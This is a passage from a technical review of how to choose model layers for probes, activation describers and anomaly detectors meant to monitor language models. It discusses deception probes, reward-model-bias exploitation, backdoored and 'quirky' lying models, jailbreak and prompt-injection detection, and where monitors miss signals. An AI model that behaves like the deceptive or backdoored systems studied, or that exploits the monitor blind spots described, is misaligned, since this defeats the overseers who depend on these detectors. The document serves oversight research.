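| Sycophancy | 19 (59.4%) | 0.940 | 0.879 on arithmetic claims | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 (62.5%) | 0.949 | 0.774 on real conversations | 6–10 |

The best layer for reading a property can differ from the best layer for changing it, as the last column confirms. For high stakes, the best block for steering ends ten layers before the best layer for detection. The researchers measured steering by its effect on the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. In most of their tests, steering hardly changed the text the model then wrote.

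Bajwa and Poesio think the best layer comes later for more complex properties. The persona in the deception prompts is a simple contrast, whereas sycophancy depends on both the reply and the truth of the user's claim. But three behaviours with three different kinds of data are too few to establish this. The best depth also varies between models. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained a high-stakes probe on the same dataset using a 70-billion-parameter model, and in their sweep they selected layer 31 of 80, about 39% of the way through the model. They compared layers by accuracy instead of AUROC, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap in depth of more than 20 percentage points.

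The chosen layer may also depend on how the probe pools tokens. The sweeps averaged over tokens, but for sycophancy the averaging probes later performed worst, and the best probe read only the final token. The sycophantic and honest replies differ mainly in their last word, and averaging dilutes this difference. A sweep with last-token probes might therefore have chosen a different layer for sycophancy.

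*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a model that processes both images and text. On one image dataset, the separation between a concept's tokens and unrelated tokens grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers. Even there, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unrelated ones. An average over all tokens can therefore hide a signal that is strong in a few of them.

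### Depth on harder data

When ten layers in a row all have an AUROC of 0.996, the scores give little basis for choosing among them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows that many public safety datasets have this problem. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in a text, reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 such datasets. On half of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples.

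Wu and Wei therefore built larger and harder datasets from minimal pairs. In their truth task, for example, the model reads that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is true, or in the United States Marine Corps, which is false. For each of seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they used 100,000 labels to train logistic probes on the last token at every layer. The last column shows how much the AUROC fell from the best layer to the final one.

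| Qwen2.5 size (parameters) | Best layer | Depth | Loss of AUROC at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, close to guessing. The final layer was never the best, but it fell short by much less in the larger models. Wu and Wei's main result is that the error left once a probe has enough labels (1 minus the AUROC) falls as a power law in the model's number of parameters, and that larger models need fewer labels to approach that error. On the truth task, the last-token probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error in the smallest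 model, and about 15 in the largest. They also tested a probe that combines all layers, which needs more labels but usually does better once it has them.

All seven best layers are much deeper than the 37.5% depth that Bajwa and Poesio chose for deception. The task may partly explain this, since the model has to recall a fact about Bruce Darnell before it can judge the statement, whereas the prompt states the persona. Wu and Wei also read a formatting token after the statement, so the model first has to carry its assessment to that token. They also used base models, which have had no chat training. A depth of 64–80% is a reasonable place to start looking for similar properties, but Wu and Wei swept layers only for the truth task, so their results don't establish that range for deception or harmful intent.

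### Why a plateau cannot pick the layer

Harder data produce a clearer peak, but a high score still doesn't show what the probe is detecting. Suppose layer 12 has a direction for "this statement is true", and layer 28 has one for "I am about to answer yes". The two always agree when the model answers honestly, so probes trained at both layers score 1.000, and adding more honest examples won't separate them. They differ only when the model gives an answer it has the information to reject. In those cases the layer 28 probe matches the false answer, so a lie monitor that relied on it would fail.

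In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when it was "Bob". They wrote twelve sets of yes-or-no questions and gave each question two labels, the correct one and the mistaken one. In the addition set, the mistaken rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each set produced 96 quirky models.

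The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers on prompts with Alice. Those answers are both the truth and the model's output, so the training data don't determine which one the probe will track. They then applied each probe to prompts with Bob and scored it on questions where the two characters disagree. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe still gives Alice's correct answers, and 0 means that it gives Bob's wrong answers instead.

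Early layers gave little signal of any kind. In the middle layers, most probes still gave the correct answer even though the model was about to give the wrong one. In later layers, the results became less predictable, and some probes matched the model's output.

The late layers still encoded the truth. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at the final layer, almost the same as on Alice's prompts. But training a probe only on Alice's prompts does not favor the direction for the truth over the direction for the output. An overseer could fix this with labelled examples of the model answering falsely, but usually doesn't have them.

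Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the earliest informative layer. A layer l counts as informative if, on familiar data,

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the highest score at any layer. The rule picks the first layer that meets this condition. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. If every layer scores below 0.5, none qualifies and the rule falls back on the middle layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, the best score was 1.000, so the threshold would be 0.975. All the layers from 11 to 20 pass, and the rule would choose layer 11 or an even earlier one.

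At the layers this rule chose, the researchers ran a harder test in which they trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, runs the model with each of the two possible answers added to the prompt and gives both activations to the probe. It reached an AUROC of 0.79. A final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers with Alice scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models to test anomaly detection, which needs no labelled examples of false answers.

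These results are good evidence that a sweep on honest data can't choose between a middle layer and a late one, but weaker evidence for the rule itself, because the researchers proposed it after seeing how transfer varied with depth in the same models. Bob's mistakes also come from light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights and may leave the model's original knowledge unusually intact. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% under light fine-tuning (both figures exclude the largest model). A model that came to deceive through ordinary training might differ more.

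### When the token embeddings win

Preferring early layers is also risky, as Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They studied models that control robots by taking a camera image and a written instruction and outputting movements. They wrote instructions that ask for the same kitchen task for harmless or harmful reasons. In one version of "turn on the stove", Maria wants it ready when she gets home, and in another the speaker wants to burn the cat's paws. They trained logistic probes, averaging over the instruction's tokens, to separate the harmless instructions from the most blunt harmful ones, and held out one of the five tasks for testing each time.

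When the search could use any layer, it chose layers at or near the input in both robot models. In OpenVLA-OFT, it chose layer 0 in four of the five rounds. Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before any computation. The AUROC there was between 0.96 and 1.00, no better than that of a bag-of-words classifier on the same instructions.

The two scores match for a simple reason. If e(tᵢ) is the embedding of token i, the average over an instruction of n tokens is (1/n) Σ e(tᵢ), and the probe computes

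w · (1/n) Σ e(tᵢ) + b = (1/n) Σ (w · e(tᵢ)) + b

At layer 0, a probe that averages over tokens is a bag-of-words classifier, because each token contributes a fixed amount, w · e(tᵢ), regardless of the other words or their order. It can learn that "burn" suggests harm and "dinner" doesn't, but it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

The highest scores in the original sweep had come from the layers that did the least processing. Karne and Balaji then excluded the first quarter of the layers, setting this limit before they looked at any results from the rest. Over five rounds, the search now chose layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21 for the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, but chose layer 14 every time for Llama-2, the language model that OpenVLA-OFT was built from. This scatter suggests that no layer in OpenVLA-OFT was clearly better than the others. The AUROC for OpenVLA-OFT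 also fell to 0.80 on instructions that stated the harm as a fact without announcing the intention.

Excluding early layers prevents the search from choosing the embeddings, but a probe at layer 14 can still rely on vocabulary, because the residual stream carries information about the words to later layers. A better remedy is to change the data so that vocabulary no longer predicts the label, as Wu and Wei tried to do with their minimal pairs. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the probe reads the same tokens in both versions, so it can't use vocabulary at layer 0 and its AUROC there must be 0.5. Their high-stakes pairs don't rule out this shortcut, because the two versions share a general situation but are worded differently.

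Including layer 0 in every sweep and training a bag-of-words classifier on the same text takes almost no extra work. If a probe at a middle layer does no better than these two baselines, the sweep provides no evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. If it does better only on data similar to its training data, it still needs to be tested on text with different wording.

### Concepts that separate at more than one depth

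A sweep that reports a single best layer can also hide a second one. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart two classes are at each layer l, relative to how much each class varies:

S(l) = |μ_A − μ_B| / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the class averages and tr Σ is the total variance within a class. Henry computed this curve for seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, in 35 models. The curve often had several peaks. A detector that splits the curve at the low points between peaks found an average of 2.2 regions per concept per model.

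In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, the separation for temporal order peaks at layer 4 (17% depth) and again at layer 12 (50%). Sentiment in the same model has its main peak at layer 10 (42%). Causation in GPT-2 XL forms a single region that spans all 48 layers. Henry tested the two temporal-order peaks by removing the concept's direction at each, which reduced the separation by 46.5% at layer 4 and 77.5% at layer 12. The direction therefore accounts for much of the separation at both layers, though this doesn't show that the model uses it to produce its answers.

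The average of 2.2 depends on how small a peak the detector counts, and a stricter detector would find fewer regions. Henry's detector counts any peak that rises above its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and merges two regions if the dip between them is shallower than 3%. S also only roughly indicates how well a probe can do, because it doesn't account for the direction in which the classes vary, so two layers with the same S can have different AUROCs. Henry published a revised version in August 2026 that corrects and retracts some of the original claims.

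Even so, separate peaks may well reflect different information. Some of Henry's regions lie in the first one or two layers, mostly for concepts with strong verbal cues, such as credibility. He suspects that these early regions reflect the words themselves. A rule that takes the earliest good layer could choose one of them if its score came close enough to the maximum. This is a reason to plot the whole curve and test a probe from each clear peak on unfamiliar data.

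According to Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a concept's direction may still be rotating at the layer where separation is greatest. A probe trained at that layer may then work poorly a few layers later, even if the concept is just as easy to separate there, so a probe needs retraining whenever it is used at a different layer.

### Are MLP outputs easier to read than the residual stream?

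All of these sweeps read the residual stream. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Cappelli of VecP Labs argues that probes should instead read the output of the MLP block before the model adds it to the stream. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on language models, so the rejection is not evidence against the claim. Cappelli reports that harmful and harmless questions are 2 to 6 times further apart in the MLP output than in the residual stream, usually at 40–70% depth. In layer 16 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, for example, the separation was 0.39 in the MLP output and 0.06 in the residual stream.

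The idea is somewhat plausible, because earlier updates in the residual stream could obscure what the current layer adds. But Cappelli measures separation as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two class averages, and this number can fall sharply without any loss of information. Suppose the average MLP output is (1, 1) for harmful questions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. These vectors are at right angles, so the separation is 1. If the residual stream then adds (9, 0) to every example, the averages become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction, and the separation drops to 0.02. But the difference between the averages is still (0, 2), and a probe that reads the second coordinate works just as well as before.

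A real residual stream adds a different vector to each example, and if those vectors vary along the second coordinate, the probe gets worse. Cappelli's measure can't distinguish this case from one where the probe doesn't get worse. The evidence has other gaps. By default, the posted code compares eight harmful questions with eight harmless ones, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I bake a cake?", which differ in vocabulary as much as in harm. The code has no separate test set, and it reads the residual stream, so running it unchanged wouldn't reproduce the MLP figures.

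The MLP output may do worse in some cases because it contains only what one block adds. If layer 10 writes a concept and no later block writes it again, a probe on the MLP output of layer 20 will miss it, while the residual stream may still carry it. To find out which activation works better for a given monitor, a researcher can store both during the same run, train the same probe on each, and compare recall at a fixed false positive rate on unfamiliar data.

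## Describing activations in sentences, and how the input layer limits what is found

An activation describer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes sentences about it. It can produce a statement like "the user is a Russian speaker writing in English" even if nobody suspected this, whereas a probe tests for one property its builder chose in advance and a vocabulary lens returns single tokens. The two main kinds of describer are natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles. Both normally read one layer at a time and can miss content that they would have found at another layer.

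### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word's input vector and writes a description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

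L = average of |h − ĥ|²

Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the description with the smaller error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Nobody has to know what h means, so an NLA can train on any text.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of these summaries, since the reconstruction error doesn't measure readability. They tracked progress with the fraction of variance explained,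 which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It was 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. So the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

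### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took activations from texts and asked about the texts, for example whether a film review was positive or what tone a system prompt had set. They also trained the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation. There were about a million examples in total. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, and the researchers add the activation v to its residual stream at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

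h' = h + |h| v / |v|

This is steering, with the strength set so that the added vector is as long as the one already there.

An oracle is more convenient than an NLA when an overseer has a specific question, but its answer can be a guess based on the question's wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by about 10% in either direction, and the oracles sometimes gave made-up answers confidently.

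### The usual layers, and a motive they missed

The Claude NLAs usually read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth but normally read at 50%, which earlier work had found to be best. Both choices avoid the early layers, where the model has combined little of the context, and the last few, where information about the next token dominates the activations.

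Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the same model that the J-lens showed to be exploiting reward-model biases. An NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned these biases and sometimes named the fictitious study that had taught the model about them. NLAs trained later, at two-thirds depth, often mentioned individual habits, such as the added chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

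Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, an AI auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information.

### Secret words that are clearer in earlier layers

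Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the effect of depth more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, then gave it activations from other layers without retraining.

One test used twenty versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The NLA described the activation at the token that opens the assistant's reply. A second model then read the description and made three guesses at the word. For six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24.

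This is surprising because the NLA was never trained on early layers, and unfamiliar input would normally make it perform worse. The word must have been considerably easier to read in those layers. But Bazzani and Mossing report the effect only for these six models, so it may not be typical even of secret words.

In the other test, the researchers knew where the content entered the model. While the model read web pages, they injected vectors for dozens of concepts at layer 12 (33% depth), at several strengths, and checked whether the NLA's description mentioned the injected concept. The description mentioned it more often when the NLA read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

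Dilution could explain part of this. Every layer after the injection adds to the stream. If the stream triples in length by layer 24 and nothing cancels the concept, the concept's share falls to a third of what it was, however strong the injection. The NLA rescales every activation to the same length, so only this share matters. Later layers may also have moved the concept to another direction or partly removed it.

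### Reading layers 8 to 35 together

Bazzani and Mossing then trained a multilayer NLA. At each token, its verbalizer receives 28 activations, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This version recovered the six secret words and the injected concepts more often than the single-layer NLA. It did about as well or better on the other tests.

The gain on injected concepts comes partly from the test's design, as the researchers acknowledge, because the new input includes the layer where they injected the concept. The secret words are better evidence because nobody chose the depth at which those models represent them. The multilayer NLA still doesn't read the first fifth of the network.

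The researchers tried two further changes, each added to the previous version.

| Change to the NLA | Clearest gain | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Read layers 8–35 instead of 24 | early secret words, concepts injected at layer 12 | similar or better on other tests |
| Add a weighted average of layer 24 at earlier tokens | the period in which a book was written | little change |
| Reward true claims during a final 50 training steps | accuracy of claims about the text | worse at finding injected concepts |

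None of this had much effect on two abilities. One was estimating a blogger's age group from activations recorded while Qwen read the blog. The other was telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. In that test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. The hint counted as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly once the researchers removed the square, and not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge had to tell the two cases apart using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

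Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, no choice of layer would help. Or the information may be there but the training doesn't reward describing it, because a fact found only at layer 12 may not help to rebuild layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing tested a related idea by making the reconstructor rebuild layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and saw no clear benefit. This is some evidence that the choice of reconstruction target isn't the main obstacle.

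Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. After the first 100 training steps, the NLAs became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and at identifying a book's period, even though their reconstruction score kept improving. An overseer who chose a layer or a training checkpoint by reconstruction alone could end up with a worse monitor.

### The best layer on average

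*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system in which a small adapter translates an activation into input for a language model, which then answers questions about the text that the activation came from. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each of six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33 of 36, and scored the answers by how closely their wording and meaning matched a reference. Quality generally rose from the early to the middle layers and was highest in the middle-to-late ones, which seems at first to contradict the results on early layers.

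The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comparison averages over many questions about topics, facts and the gist of short passages, while Bazzani and Mossing looked for one known item at a time. Suppose a describer can report 60 of 100 items from layer 24 and only 35 from layer 12, but five of those 35 can't be read at layer 24. Layer 24 is better on average, but a monitor that reads only that layer will miss those five items, which could include the secret.

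The tests also differ in design. Training a separate adapter for each layer tests how much a describer can learn to read from that layer, whereas Bazzani and Mossing's comparison tests how well one NLA transfers to layers it wasn't trained on. Poor transfer would have favoured layer 24, so it can't explain why earlier layers did better.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar split within a single tool. Their oracles classified texts about equally well from 25% to 75% depth, including at 33% and 66%, which they had not been trained on. But on three tests of hidden information, including secret words, they did worse at 75% than at 50%. Comparing layers only by ordinary classification would have missed this difference. At 0% and 10% depth even classification was much worse, but the oracles had not been trained on layers that early, so the information may be present there in a form they hadn't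 learned to read.

A middle-to-late layer is therefore a reasonable default for general descriptions. When the overseer is looking for a particular kind of content, it makes sense to plant examples of it and compare several layers.

### Invented details

NLAs often produce false claims about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate barely changed during training. In one case, the model had read a passage about Korean historical records, and the NLA wrongly described the passage as naming a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were correct more often than isolated ones. An overseer can check these claims against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's intentions that way.

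Bazzani and Mossing found that penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number, but apparently by making the NLA's descriptions vaguer. They therefore applied the penalty only briefly, at the end of training.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The reconstruction score measures whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can do this and still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an extreme example, in which a natural language autoencoder (NLA) was started on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements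 were implausible.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one publicly released NLA by giving its reconstructor two descriptions and checking which produced a vector closer to the real activation. The correct description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with a description of an activation from another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test assumes that the NLA's own description is true, though it may not be entirely true, and covers only claims that can be checked against the conversation.

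Interventions provide better evidence that a description reflects something the model uses. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice but doubt that it is a belief about rewards, since the edited vector might work like a new instruction. An overseer who only needs an alarm doesn't have to settle that question, but it matters more when someone uses the description as evidence of a model's motives.

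### When an oracle learns to leave something out

Training a describer on the suspect model to reduce errors can create a blind spot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained describers, called oracles, on layer 18 activations from versions of Qwen3-8B with secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret in 94% of tests, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still decodable inside the oracle, so reading another layer of the suspect model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

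This doesn't happen to every describer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their auditing NLA from the misaligned model, and it still exposed the motive. But they trained it on generic text with a different objective, so its success doesn't show that an oracle trained on a suspect model is safe to use.

### Tokens that the describer never reads

An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Applying it to only a sample of tokens saves money but can miss short passages. In a blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens per transcript, and it flagged awareness of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it.

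Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of tokens and described the average. For secret words, which appear mainly at the start of the reply, wider windows made recovery steadily worse. But when Qwen had invented a fact after a tool failed, signs of the fabrication were spread across the invented passage, so detection improved as the window grew, until the window extended beyond that passage.

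## Detecting abnormal activations layer by layer

A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it must detect. Overseers often lack these because they may never have seen the model deceive a user or respond to a hidden trigger. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. It measures the model's usual activations and flags any run that departs from them, but it doesn't identify what is wrong.

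In 2022, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even if the outputs look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier with a backdoor. The classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane, or because someone has added a checkerboard pattern. The activations may differ between these two cases even though the label is the same.

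### Measuring distance from normal behaviour

1. Collect trusted runs in which the model behaves normally, on inputs like those it will see in use.
2. Store the activations at a fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt, after every layer.
3. For each layer, compute the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.
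4. Score a new activation x by its Mahalanobis distance, d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
5. Choose a threshold using trusted runs that played no part in step 3, for example the distance that only 1% of them exceed.
6. Plant some anomalies and measure how many the detector catches at that threshold.

The distance scales each deviation by how much normal activations vary in that direction. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so normal activations have a standard deviation of 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The deviations (2, 0) and (0, 2) have equal length, but their distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4, so only the second is rare.

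The distance also depends on correlations between dimensions. If two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The deviation (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.03, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47, although each coordinate alone is only one standard deviation from its average. A detector that ignores correlations gives both deviations a distance of 1.41.

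### The detector for quirky models

Mallen and colleagues tried this method on their quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes for "Bob". They used a vector of their truth probe's outputs, one per layer, instead of raw activations. They computed μ and Σ from Alice's easiest questions, then tested whether the distance separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest.

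The two best kinds of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95, and all seven averaged at least 0.90. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but weaker for capital cities, science questions and book authors, where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob.

The correlation example suggests why joining the layers could help. The probes in the middle and late layers usually agree on Alice's questions but may disagree on Bob's, so a pair of outputs can be unusual even when each is ordinary on its own. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mallen and colleagues did not report how much each layer contributed.

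### Harder tests with new names

A detector fitted only to prompts containing "Alice" could score well by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each character. In Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better with the extra names on every task except modular addition, so some of the original AUROC of 0.95 probably came from the names.

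They also compared many features and scores. The local outlier factor flags an activation if the space around it is much emptier than the space around its nearest neighbours. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. Quantum entropy, the score used in the last row of the table, also needs a batch of unlabelled test runs and looks for directions in which those runs vary more than the trusted ones.

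| What the detector reads | Score | Average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Residual stream | local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer | local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | number of features never active in trusted runs | not reported | 0.74 |
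| Answers to rephrased questions | size of the change | 0.51 | not reported |
| Residual stream, with unlabelled test runs | quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table gives the results of the Mahalanobis detector at a single layer in each model.

| Task | Mistral, layer 25 of 32 | Llama, layer 10 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
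| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Population of a city | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.62 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.73 | 0.53 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Science questions | 0.38 | 0.52 (quirk not learned) |

Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on three of these tasks, so there was little to detect. Without these tasks, its average with the detector that combines all layers rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. But detection also failed on sentiment, where the model did behave differently for Bob. This failure is more worrying because it shows that a clear change in behaviour does not always produce a large Mahalanobis distance.

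These results are weaker evidence about depth than the layer numbers suggest. Johnston and colleagues list the same "best" layer for a given detector on every task, and its score is sometimes below the average over all layers. They also describe the Llama detector as strong in deeper layers, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of layer 10. Combining the layers did not clearly improve detection. Over ten tasks, Llama's combined score averaged 0.74, compared with 0.77 for layer 10 alone, although nobody would have known in advance to pick layer 10.

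Changing the score made little difference, because detectors that read activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads were more independent of these. In Mistral, on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, one such detector reached 0.96, while the local outlier factor on the residual stream scored 0.51.

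### Different anomalies at different depths

Research on older language models shows the role of depth more clearly. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT and two related 12-layer models. It fitted a Gaussian to the token activations at each layer, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences, and then compared pairs of normal and anomalous sentences. Its score, the negative log-likelihood, rises with the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

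In RoBERTa, the best of the three models, grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating the food" stood out from layers 3–4 onwards. Semantic errors, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway", usually stood out only from about layer 9. Violations of common sense, such as prosecutors accusing sheriffs instead of defendants, did not stand out at any layer. This order is not a general rule, because one set of semantic errors stood out as early as the grammatical ones, and in the other two models only grammatical errors stood out.

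The common-sense result also shows that the method can miss a difference that the model's predictions capture, because the odd sentence can still produce activations within the normal range. On the set with the sheriffs, RoBERTa gave the sensible word a higher probability in 94% of pairs, but the anomaly score was right in only 49%, even at its best layer.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) also found differences in depth among attacks. They took the change each layer makes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, δₖ = hₖ₊₁ − hₖ, and measured how far it was from its average over 200 clean prompts. They divided each dimension by its standard deviation and ignored correlations between dimensions. The table gives the average AUROC for 14 backdoors in each model.

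| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | Backdoors with their best layer in each third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3, 7 and 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0, 5 and 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0, 3 and 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0, 4 and 10 |

The best single layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the backdoor. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, stood out most at layers 0–5, and prompt injections at layers 9–25. Min and colleagues call the evidence for these three ranges preliminary.

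They attribute the early signal from jailbreaks to unusual patterns of tokens. Li and colleagues similarly found that scores in BERT's lower layers mostly reflected how rare a word was. If early layers mainly react to strange text, a detector there could easily catch a jailbreak that ends in a string of odd characters but miss one written in ordinary prose.

### One layer, a few layers or all of them

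No single layer was best for every attack, so Min and colleagues standardised each layer's score, put the scores into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance. On average, about 1% of triggered backdoor prompts got past this detector in three of the models, and 4.2% in Llama-3. These averages leave out two models that showed the backdoor behaviour even without the trigger. In those models, normal and triggered runs looked alike, and about 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector.

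The detector also flagged 12–16% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests, above the researchers' target of 10%. Even 10% would be far too high for routine monitoring, where harmful cases are rare.

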